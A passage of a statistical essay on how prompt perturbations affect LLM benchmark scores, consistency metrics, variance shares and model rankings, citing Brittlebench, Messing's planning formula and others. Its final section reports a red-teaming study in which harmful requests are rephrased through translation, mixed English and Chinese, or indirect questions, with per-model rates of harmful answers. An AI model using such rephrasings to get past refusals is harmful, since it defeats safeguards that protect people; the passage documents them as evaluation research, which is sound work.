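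The worst variant's score and the range depend on which marks share a column. If item 3's one right answer moves from variant 2 to variant 3, all three variants score 50%, so the range falls from 50 points to 0 and the worst variant's score rises. Strict accuracy, any-variant accuracy and consistency stay the same. With free paraphrases, the columns are arbitrary, because the second paraphrase of one question has nothing in common with the second paraphrase of the next. The worst variant's score and the range are more useful when a column is a real choice, such as a template that a company would use for every prompt.

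Like the any-failure rate, some of these summaries change as a tester adds variants, even if the variants have no effect. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording, will get every variant right 73% of the time if there are three, but only 39% of the time if there are nine. If chance gives each variant's score a standard deviation of 1 point, the range across ten variants will average about 3 points.

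The consistency of 83% is based on whether answers were marked right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. Comparing the answers themselves can give a much lower figure. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen-3 0.6B had a consistency of 84.0% when they compared marks and 66.7% when they compared its numerical answers.

They also report strict, expected and any-variant accuracy for 13 models. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on the original wording and 73.7% on average, but its strict accuracy was 58.5% and its any-variant accuracy was 85.7%. They treat the any-variant figure as an estimate of the knowledge that the model contains but can't always retrieve, arguing that a model is very unlikely to produce a correct free-form answer by chance. That argument is good for names and dates but weaker for TruthfulQA, where a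 question about a popular belief may have only two plausible answers.

Another of their experiments suggests that this hidden knowledge is hard to use. They told models to paraphrase each question before answering. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model declined to answer far less often.

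When marks are only right or wrong, any-variant accuracy minus strict accuracy equals the share of items with mixed marks (75% − 25% = 50% in the example), which gives a quick check on published figures. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues report an any-variant accuracy of 96.5%, but a strict accuracy of 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. The first table also implies mixed marks on about 26.5% of the problems, which matches 96.5 − 70.0, so 70.0% is probably correct.

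### Problems with relative drops

Studies of adversarial prompts often report the performance drop rate:

drop rate = 1 − (perturbed score / original score)

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe two problems with using the relative drop in score. First, it is asymmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%, so one large gain can outweigh several large losses in an average. Second, it is undefined when the original score is 0 and the perturbed score isn't, and earlier studies left out such items.

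Leaving out undefined values distorts the average most when testers calculate the drop rate for each item and each answer is simply right or wrong. This excludes every item that the model got wrong on the canonical prompt but right on some perturbed version, so the average can never show an improvement. In the example, item 1 has a drop of 0, and item 2 has a drop of 0.5 because the model got one of its two perturbed versions wrong. Item 3 has no defined value, and item 4 counts as 0 because nothing changed. The average drop is therefore one-sixth, although the model scored 50% on the canonical prompt and 50% on the two perturbed versions combined. Calculating the rate once, from the two overall scores, gives the correct drop of 0.

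Ackerman and colleagues recommend a measure called Cohen's h, which they divide by π so that it runs from −1 to 1:

h = (2/π) × (arcsin √perturbed − arcsin √original)

Cohen's h divided by π is 0.5 for a rise from 10% to 80% and −0.5 for the reverse, and it is defined even when the original score is 0. But it's harder to interpret than a difference in percentage points, since a rise from 50% to 60% has about the same h as a rise from 90% to 95%. For most readers, the two scores and the difference between them are clearer.

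### Flips that cancel out

When Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", about 50 of each model's 1,172 answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.85 points on average, or about 10 questions. If all 50 changes were between right and wrong, about 30 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong ones became right.

A difference of 10 is weak evidence that the swaps do harm. If each of the 50 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, the difference would have a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7. The 50 changes are harder to attribute to chance, because Tran's scoring takes the option with the highest probability and involves no random sampling. But this kind of scoring has overstated models' sensitivity in other tests, so there might be fewer changes if the models wrote out their answers.

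Faghih and colleagues found a case where gains and losses of correct answers cancelled exactly. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on 385 TruthfulQA questions, both on the original wording and by majority vote over the paraphrases, but the verdict changed on 89 questions (23.1%). Their flip rates imply that the model lost 22 right answers and gained 22 others. The remaining 45 changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, so counting only changes in correctness roughly halves the 23.1%.

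Ackerman and colleagues showed the cancellation by averaging h twice, once with its sign and once without. For Flan-T5-XXL on a set of factual questions, the signed average was 0.00 and the unsigned average was 0.06. The unsigned average was larger in 20 of their 21 combinations of model and dataset. In the exception, the model got 97% of the original questions right, which left few wrong answers for a perturbation to correct.

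### Splitting the variance

Variance decomposition assigns the variation in the marks to its sources. Half of the 12 marks in the example are 1, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This total splits into a part between items and a part within them:

total variance = variance of the item averages + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of variants on which the model answers item i correctly. The values of pᵢ for the four items are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their variance is 0.139. Results on items 1 and 4 are the same for every variant, so their within-item variance is 0, while items 2 and 3 each have a within-item variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222. The average within-item variance over the four items is 0.111, or 44% of the total variance.

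The three wordings average 0.50, 0.75 and 0.25. The variance of these averages is 0.042, or 17% of the total variance. The rest of the within-item variance comes from wordings that help on some items and hurt on others.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Some items are easier than others | 0.139 | 55.6% |
| Some variants score higher than others | 0.042 | 16.7% |
| Particular wordings suit particular items | 0.069 | 27.8% |

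The share of variance that comes from the prompt therefore has at least two values for this table, 44% and 17%. If item 3's right answer moves to variant 3, as before, the 17% becomes 0 and the 44% stays the same.

Romanou and colleagues use the larger quantity in Brittlebench. Their brittleness score is the within-item variance summed over the benchmarks, divided by the total variance summed the same way. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and over 25% for the commercial ones. When they grouped by benchmark instead, it was over half on MMLU and GPQA.

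A ratio like this can be high because answers change a lot or because the total variance is small. For right-or-wrong marks, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is half the chance that two randomly drawn variants of an item get different marks. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues report this chance as 0.08 for GPT-4.1 and 0.23 for Qwen-3 0.6B, so the small model's marks changed nearly three times as often. But GPT-4.1 was right about 90% of the time, so its total variance was only 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the small model. Halving these chances and dividing by the total variance gives a within-item share of a little over 40% for GPT-4.1 and about 47% for the small model. From the shares alone, the two models would seem almost equally sensitive to wording.

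Guessing also raises the within-item share of variance, because a model that guesses afresh on every variant has almost all its variance within items, whatever the perturbation. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares on MMLU and GPQA to saturation, meaning that most models already have the knowledge these benchmarks test. That may be true of MMLU, but GPQA's questions are very hard, so unsure models changing their guesses may better explain the high share there.

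Brittlebench ran each prompt once, so its within-item variance includes run-to-run variation. If two identical runs give different marks on a share D of items, this variation adds about D/2 to the within-item variance. Suppose a model scores 80%, close to Claude Opus 4.5's average on the clean prompts, and D is 4%. The total variance is then 0.16, and run-to-run variation accounts for 0.02 of it, or 12.5%, which would be half of a 25% brittleness score. Romanou and colleagues assume that run-to-run variation is negligible, but they let the models write out reasoning before answering, and long responses are more likely to differ between runs.

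### Messing's model and planning formula

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, asks how far a test's average score would move if the tester had picked other items, wordings or judges. The framework adapts generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests marked by human raters. It describes each mark Y with a mixed model:

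Y = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + τₕ + λₘ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + (ατ)ᵢₕ + (φτ)ᵥₕ + (αλ)ᵢₘ + (φλ)ᵥₘ + ε + ρ

Here μ is the overall average, and the next four terms are the effects of item i, prompt variant v, temperature h and model m. "Model" can mean a judge or the model being tested. The bracketed terms are interactions. For example, (αλ)ᵢₘ is large if one judge is unusually strict about one item. The term ε is the effect specific to a single combination of item, variant, temperature and model, and ρ is the variation between identical runs.

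The model is "mixed" because it has both random and fixed effects. Items and variants are random, since the tester wants to draw conclusions about all the items and wordings that could have been in the test. Temperatures and language models are fixed, since testers usually choose them deliberately.

A small pilot study that crosses all these factors gives an estimate of the variance σ² from each source. The planning formula then predicts the variance of the average score for any design with N items, V variants, M judges and R repeats:

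Var = σ²(α)/N + σ²(φ)/V + σ²(λ)/M + σ²(αφ)/(NV) + σ²(αλ)/(NM) + σ²(φλ)/(VM) + σ²(ατ)/N + σ²(φτ)/V + σ²(ε)/(NVM) + σ²(ρ)/(NVMR)

The square root of this variance is the standard error. Adding items shrinks only the terms divided by N, so a huge test with one wording and one judge keeps all the error from that wording and that judge. For example, suppose the item variance is 0.10, the average score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points across wordings and 5 points across judges, and the other terms are 0.

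| Design | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 variant, 1 judge | 200 | 5.8 points |
| 2,000 items, 1 variant, 1 judge | 2,000 | 5.4 points |
| 200 items, 1 variant, 3 judges | 600 | 4.2 points |
| 200 items, 3 variants, 3 judges | 1,800 | 3.8 points |

Adding two judges cuts the error by more than a quarter, while using ten times as many items barely reduces it. The number of repeats appears only in the last term of the formula, which is already divided by all the other counts, so adding repeats is usually the least useful way to improve an estimate of an average. Repeats are still essential for counting flips. In Messing's simulations on MMLU, running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the formula.

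Messing also shows how ordinary confidence intervals fail. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, he replaced the voters with judge models. The target was the average over three judges and five wordings. An ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around that one judge's results. This failure matters only for claims that go beyond the judge and wording used.

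The same problem affects Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its published intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

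If all three judges make the same mistake, averaging their scores won't correct it, and the formula will still give a small standard error because the judges agree closely. Messing says that the framework measures reliability, and that finding out which judge is right takes human labels or items with known answers.

### Judges in a safety benchmark

Messing applied the framework to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which funded his salary for the work. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models as safe or unsafe. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most of the disagreement came from a few borderline responses. The table shows the largest shares of the variance in the average safety score.

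| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges' overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to particular wordings | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve judges account for 73% of the variance, and this share stays between 68% and 83% when any one judge is left out. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judgments. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many judgments as the original setup.

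"Wording" here means the wording of the instructions to the judge. Messing treated each request and its response as a fixed item, so the figure of under 0.5% doesn't show whether rewording a harmful request changes what the model does.

The shares also depend on the design. They seem to describe the full one, with five wordings and three judges, where the formula divides the judge term by 3 and the wording-by-judge term by 15. Multiplying back gives 43.8 × 3 ≈ 131 for judges and 12.4 × 15 = 186 for wording-by-judge, compared with 50 for judge-by-item and 21 for items. In a test with one judge and one wording, the largest source of error would then be how that judge responds to that wording, at nearly half of the variance. The same arithmetic reproduces the 49% cut, which suggests that the shares do describe the full design.

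### Why one study finds half and another 2.7%

On MMLU, Brittlebench attributes over half of the variance to perturbations, whereas Messing finds that the terms involving prompt wording account for 2.7%. Both studies use recent models and mark answers right or wrong, but they vary different things and use different denominators to calculate the shares.

Messing requires every variant to keep the same task, benchmark question, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The four MMLU variants therefore reword only the instructions around the question, and their average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Brittlebench has 15 perturbations, several of which damage the question itself. By default, these put typing errors into about half of the words, split or merge about 30% of them, or scatter runs of up to ten spaces through the text. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a more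 aggressive set of perturbations would automatically raise their scores, which are meant for comparing models on the same set.

The denominators explain another part of the gap. Brittlebench divides by the variance of single marks, and Messing by the variance of the whole test's average, in which differences between wordings have partly averaged out. Suppose a model's variance is half between items and half within them, and every variant has the same average score. With 200 questions in four wordings, as in Messing's test, the formula divides the first half by 200 and the second by 800:

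share from wording = (0.5/800) / (0.5/200 + 0.5/800) = 20%

Changing the denominator reduces the 50% to 20%, which is still far above 2.7%. Messing also analysed three models together, but this can't account for the rest of the gap. His analysis counts a wording that makes one model fail on one question in ε instead of in the prompt terms, but the sources he lists already add up to 99.8%, so ε is too small to include flips at Brittlebench's rate. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the perturbations and the run-to-run variation that Brittlebench can't separate out.

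Answers that the scoring program fails to read can also inflate the prompt's share of the variance. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU variant that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses broke off before giving a letter. He excluded this variant because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the prompt's share would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

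Brittlebench may include failures of this kind. When Romanou and colleagues added quotation marks as padding to prompts that contained worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7% on multiple-choice questions, well below chance. Their program accepts only answers inside a particular tag, so the model probably left out the tag or didn't finish its responses.

To find out how much each difference matters, a researcher could run both sets of variants on the same MMLU questions and models, with several runs per prompt and a judge to read the answers. They could then calculate both shares for each set.

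## Does the ranking of models survive?

Many people look at a benchmark only to see which model is better. A perturbation that costs every model 8 points won't change their choice, but one that costs a single model 3 points might. Suppose model A leads model B by g points on the canonical prompts, and a perturbation costs A a points and B b points. A's new lead is

new lead = g − (a − b)

If model A outscores model B by g on the original test, B overtakes A on the perturbed test only if A's loss exceeds B's by more than g. So a ranking by score on the perturbed test depends on both the original gaps between models and their losses, while a ranking by robustness depends only on the losses. Either ranking can change while the other stays the same.

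### Two rankings in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues applied 15 perturbations, one at a time, to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, GPQA, MathQA (maths problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). The table shows each model's average clean score and, for each family, the points it lost under the most damaging perturbation. None of the prompts had worked examples. The figures come from the version of the paper dated 23 October 2026, so older citations may give different ones.

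| Model | Clean score | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
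| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0 |

Word-level noise covers six perturbations, including typing errors, deleted small words and stray spaces. The other families have three each, so they have fewer chances to produce a bad result. The headline loss of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 21.61 points when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end.

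Claude Opus 4.5 scores higher than GPT-5 on the clean prompts and under all 15 perturbations. Which model is more robust depends on the type of perturbation. GPT-5 loses less than Claude Opus 4.5 under padding (0.77 points against 1.87) but much more under paraphrase (5.66 against 0.38).

The paraphrase result is more convincing than the padding result. GPT-5 lost at least 4.5 points under each of the three kinds of paraphrase, while Claude's score moved by less than half a point. The padding result comes from taking the worst of three perturbations. Quotation marks lowered Claude's score, but spaces and line breaks raised it. Over all three, Claude gained 0.2 points while GPT-5 stayed level. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the two models' 95% intervals overlapped in both families. But both models answered the same questions, so an interval for the difference between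 their losses would be a fairer test.

GPT-5's losses also look suspiciously uniform. It lost at least 3.5 points under all 12 perturbations other than padding, even when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Something about the runs, such as more answers in a form the program couldn't read, might explain part of this. Running GPT-5 on the clean prompts again would be an easy check.

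### How often the order changed

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation. Applying a single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average Spearman's rho between the two rankings was lowest for padding with line breaks (0.63) and quotation marks (0.67), and highest for split words (0.88) and spaces around punctuation (0.91). With worked examples, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.97.

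For six models, rho is 0.94 if two neighbours in the ranking swap places and 0.66 if one model falls three places. A rho of 0.91 therefore corresponds to slightly more than one such swap per benchmark, and 0.63 to a major change in the ranking.

The order is much steadier when the scores are averaged over the six benchmarks. Without worked examples, only 6 of the 15 perturbations change it, each by swapping one pair of adjacent models. The swapped models are at most 3.0 points apart on the clean prompts. No model crosses the 9.3-point gap between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B.

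Most of the perturbations that change this order are not the most damaging ones. Typing errors lower the score of each of the six models by between 7 and 10 points without changing the order. The three paraphrases barely lower any model's score, but each of them swaps the two 70B Llama models, which start only 1.7 points apart. The paraphrases raise one model's score by about 2 points and lower the other's by nearly 1.

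Averaging scores across benchmarks doesn't always keep the ranking stable. When prompts included worked examples, typing errors lowered Qwen3-32B's average by 18.3 points and moved it from first place to fourth. Rankings on the individual benchmarks hardly changed under the same perturbation (rho 0.95), so most of that loss probably came from one or two benchmarks.

Larger reversals appeared on GSM8K. Qwen3-32B led Llama 3.3 70B 65.1% to 53.8% on clean prompts, but trailed 20.5% to 49.2% on padded prompts. Adding context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, raised Llama's score to 65.6%. The added text may have changed how Llama laid out its answers, since it seems unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic by 12 points.

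### The missing rerun

The 63% has no control, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. Their results don't show how often the models' order would have changed if they had run the clean prompts twice.

An invented example shows how much run-to-run variation could matter. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and 10% of each model's marks change between identical runs. The formula from the section on run-to-run variation gives each model's score a standard deviation of 1 point. If two models are truly 1 point apart, two runs will put them in different orders about 36% of the time. If a ranking has two such pairs and they are independent, it would change on about 60% of reruns, which is close to the published figure for perturbations.

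However, if only 1% of the marks change between runs, two models 1 point apart will swap places on just 2.5% of reruns. If Romanou and colleagues are right that run-to-run variation was negligible, the perturbations caused most of the changes. Running the six open models once more on the clean prompts would show whether they are right.

### Earlier evidence that rankings change

Much of the field's worry about rankings goes back to Mizrahi and colleagues, who found that on 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of prompt wordings gave mostly opposite rankings of the models. This is a worst-case result. They had about 200 wordings per task, or roughly 20,000 pairs, and scored each wording on only 100 examples, so some pairs would disagree badly by chance.

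They also calculated Kendall's W, which summarises how well all the wordings agree. For m wordings and n models,

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over all the wordings, and R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With this many wordings, W almost equals the average Spearman's rho over all pairs of rankings.

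W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. The models had at most 15 billion parameters and are now very old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

*When Benchmarks are Targets*, also from 2024, found that rankings on multiple-choice tests depend on the order and labels of the options. Like a reworded instruction, a new set of labels applies to every question at once.

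### Studies that find stable rankings

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found more stable rankings. Kendall's tau between its models' ranking on the original questions and their ranking on paraphrased versions was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

Kostić and colleagues say that synonyms and syntactic changes both destabilise leaderboards on complex tasks. They call two rankings strictly equivalent if tau is above 0.9 and moderately equivalent if it is above 0.8. The table shows tau for their 23 models, calculated from their rounded published scores, so the second decimal is approximate.

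| Benchmark | Tau with synonyms | Tau with syntactic changes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| AMEGA | 0.90 | 0.88 |

By this calculation, even the least stable ranking is close to the 0.9 line. The two studies' numbers differ much less than their descriptions of those numbers.

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each model described an alien creature, and three judge models counted how many of ten features, such as movement and reproduction, differed from those of Earth animals. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen then reworded the prompt in five ways, for example by replacing "alien planet" with "a planet other than Earth".

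The rank correlation (rho) between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, and only one of the 15 pairs reached 0.9. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on four of the six wordings and lower on the other two. Qwen3.8 27B fell from fourth place on the original wording to ninth on one of the others. The top and bottom of the ranking changed less, with Ministral 3 14B first on four wordings and GPT-6 Luna last on five.

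The 0.9 threshold was probably too high for the amount of data. Each model gave 30 responses to the original wording but only ten to each new one. Judging by how much scores varied between responses to the original prompt, even two sets of ten responses to the same wording would correlate at only about 0.84. Sampling noise accounts for much of the shortfall, though probably not for the lowest values.

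### Explaining the disagreement

| Study | Models | What changed | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues | 16 | Instructions, simple language tasks | W from 0.27 to 0.54 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | 11 | Instructions, reasoning tasks | W from 0.63 to 0.87 |
| *On Robustness and Reliability* | 34 | Wording of each question | Tau above 0.9 |
| Kostić and colleagues | 23 | Synonyms or syntax | Tau from about 0.88 to 0.99 |
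| Romanou and colleagues | 6 | 15 perturbations, no worked examples | Average rho from 0.63 to 0.91 |
| Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen | 10 | One creative prompt | Rho from 0.58 to 0.97 |

**Gaps between models.** The results of Kostić and colleagues fit this explanation well. Synonyms lowered scores far more on MMLU than on AMEGA, yet the MMLU ranking barely changed. The 18 models that scored above 60% on MMLU all lost similar amounts, between 7.6 and 10.2 points. On AMEGA, 15 models scored within 6 points of each other on a 50-point scale, and losses of 0.1 to 2.4 points were enough to reorder them. Whether a ranking survives depends on how unevenly the models lose points compared with the gaps between their scores, so the average loss is a poor guide.

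A high tau over a wide range of models doesn't guarantee a reliable order at the top, which is the part most readers care about. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.87. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so one swap lowers it by less than 0.004. The top five models in *On Robustness and Reliability* had average scores between 83% and 87%. If their order reversed completely and nothing else changed, tau would still be 0.96. The paper's list also includes models that score no better than guessing, which are easy to tell from the leaders without a benchmark.

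How much a perturbation changes the ranking depends partly on whether every question shares the change. A paraphrase study rewords each question separately. Some new wordings suit model A and others suit model B, and over thousands of questions these effects mostly cancel. *On Robustness and Reliability* reduces them further by taking each model's median score over 1,000 random mixtures of wordings. Its rank correlation (tau) shows that the original wording ranks models much as an average wording would. Every question shares a new instruction or template, so its effect doesn't cancel in this way, and the tau doesn't show that two particular instructions would rank models alike.

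Brittlebench only partly fits this explanation. The two kinds of padding that changed the rankings most are the same for every question, but so is padding with spaces, which changed them less (rho = 0.87).

The rigid scoring rules that Hua and colleagues criticised may also have affected the results of Mizrahi and colleagues. On the reasoning tasks, where rankings agreed better, every prompt included an example of the expected answer format. On a rhyming task without such an example, the models Falcon and Vicuna both scored 74% with their best instruction but averaged only 17% and 15% across instructions. Many of the failures were probably in following the instruction or the format, since both models could find rhymes when given their best instruction.

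Unreadable answers may also have affected the scores in Brittlebench. In a separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues left out questions whose answers their program couldn't extract. Without that reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.0% on clean prompts in this analysis, compared with 78.6% in the main results. The separate analysis pools all the questions instead of averaging the benchmarks, which explains part of the difference, but unreadable answers may explain some of it. They might also help explain why Qwen3-4B, a tiny model, outscores GPT-5 in the main table, though GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting may also have contributed.

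Rankings agreed less on simple language tasks than on reasoning tasks, and less on AMEGA than on MMLU. But these tasks differ in their scoring and in the gaps between models, so it's unclear how much the task itself matters. A cleaner comparison would use two tasks with the same answer format, and models whose scores are about as far apart on one task as on the other.

Gaps and scoring have the best support of these explanations. The effect of the number of models follows from the formula for tau, so it needs no experiment to confirm it.

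### Is robustness one trait?

A rough check using the Brittlebench table gives testers no reason to use one family of perturbations as a substitute for another, such as typing errors for padding. When the table's eight models are ranked by their losses in each of the four families, rho between pairs of rankings runs from −0.48 (padding and paraphrase) to 0.38 (word-level noise and paraphrase). With eight models, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to rule out chance, so these values don't prove that the families are unrelated.

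In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They changed the information in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. In each, they removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which makes 12 families of perturbation. Ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work such as investment banking, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of work across everyday software.

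Many of these changes go beyond rewording. In one task, Xu and colleagues deleted a company's valuation multiple from the notes of an earlier conversation. The figure was still in a slide deck, but the agent never looked for it and answered 2,097 million dollars instead of the correct 5,871.6 million. Because the goal and the right answer stayed the same, this is a fair test of whether an agent copes with bad information, but it provides little evidence about the effect of wording.

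The reported correlations between the 12 families range from 0.13 to 0.66. The average was 0.45 for families that change the same place and 0.37 for families that make the same kind of change in different places. These correlations show that different families tend to break the same tasks. The calculation first removes each model's average loss in each family, so it can't show whether a model that resists one family resists the others.

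Comparing the two benchmarks addresses the question more directly. The table shows what share of its clean score each of five models lost, averaged over the 12 families.

| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.6% | 23.6% |

Across all ten models, the two robustness rankings are almost uncorrelated (rho = 0.05). The two DeepSeek models differ greatly on APEX-Agents but hardly at all on Toolathlon.

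Noise could explain much of this, however. Each clean score comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so one task is worth 4 points. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan-3-High solved 4 tasks in the clean run and lost 48.1% of its score. If it had solved 3, the loss would have been 31% and it would have ranked seventh instead of ninth. The two rankings might therefore look unrelated even if robustness is a single trait. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point fall on APEX-Agents is harder to explain by noise.

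Perturbation changed the ranking of models by score less on Toolathlon than on APEX-Agents. The correlation (rho) between the clean and perturbed rankings is 0.98 on Toolathlon. It is 0.65 on APEX-Agents, mostly because DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped from first to seventh. The average relative loss was nevertheless smaller on APEX-Agents (21.8%) than on Toolathlon (26.4%).

A better test of whether robustness is a single trait would need around 30 models, several perturbation families at matched doses, and repeated runs. The tester would split the questions in half and check how well each model's loss on one half predicts its loss on the other. That result gives a ceiling for the correlations between families. A single robustness score would make sense if losses under typing errors predicted losses under padding about as well as one half of the padding questions predicts the other. On present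 evidence, testers should measure each family that their claim covers.

### Deciding whether a lead is safe to report

Suppose a tester finds that model A beats model B by 3 points and wants to say so publicly.

1. **Decide which score the claim is about.** Mizrahi and colleagues suggest each model's best instruction for a company that will build one fixed prompt into its product, and the average over instructions for a general comparison. The best instruction needs checking on new questions, because the highest of many noisy scores is too high.
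2. **Choose the families and doses before looking at the results.** Otherwise it is too easy to find a family in which the preferred model wins.
3. **Run both models on the same questions and variants.** Repeat the canonical prompts, and count how many answers the scoring rule can't read for each model. If one model has many more unreadable answers, fix the rule before going on.
4. **Calculate the lead question by question.** For each question, subtract B's average mark over the variants from A's. Working with these differences removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both models.
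5. **Put an interval around the average lead.** If each question has its own paraphrases, resample the questions. If the wordings are shared templates, the interval also has to include the variation between templates.
6. **Look at each family separately.** An average lead of 3 points could be 8 points with typing errors and −2 with paraphrases.

With N questions and V shared templates, a shortened form of Messing's planning formula gives the rough standard error of the lead:

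SE = √( s² / N + t² / V )

where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences and t is the standard deviation of the lead from template to template. Suppose s is 40 points and t is 2.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval for a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 1 template | 2.7 | −2.3 to 8.3 |
| 2,000 questions, 1 template | 2.2 | −1.3 to 7.3 |
| 2,000 questions, 5 templates | 1.3 | 0.5 to 5.5 |

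With one template, this lead is unreliable however many questions the test uses, and the tester cannot estimate t. With five templates, the lead barely holds, though estimating t from so few templates makes the true interval a little wider.

If the interval excludes zero and A leads in every family the claim covers, the tester can report that A is better for that use. If the interval excludes zero but B clearly leads in one family, the tester should name that family in the same sentence that reports A's lead. If the interval includes zero, the tester should conclude that the test can't separate the two models. A tester who compares many models should also widen the intervals, because among 45 pairs of equally good models, about two will look different by chance.

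## Does the safety conclusion survive?

A conclusion about a model's safety may or may not hold under a different perturbation, depending on whether it is about an average, a comparison between models, or the model's response to a particular request. For example, rewording the requests may barely change a model's average rate of harmful help, even though the model now helps with different requests.

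### 370 harmful requests in five forms

Zhou and colleagues put each of their 370 harmful requests into five forms: the canonical English prompt, a paraphrase made by translating it out of English and back, a Chinese translation, an English version with its noun phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They prepared the texts in advance, so every model received the same ones. If the models had translated the requests themselves, some refusals might have been refusals to translate rather than to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response contained usable harmful content. The table shows the percentage of requests that got such a response.

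| Model | Canonical prompt | Paraphrase | Chinese translation | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect question | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

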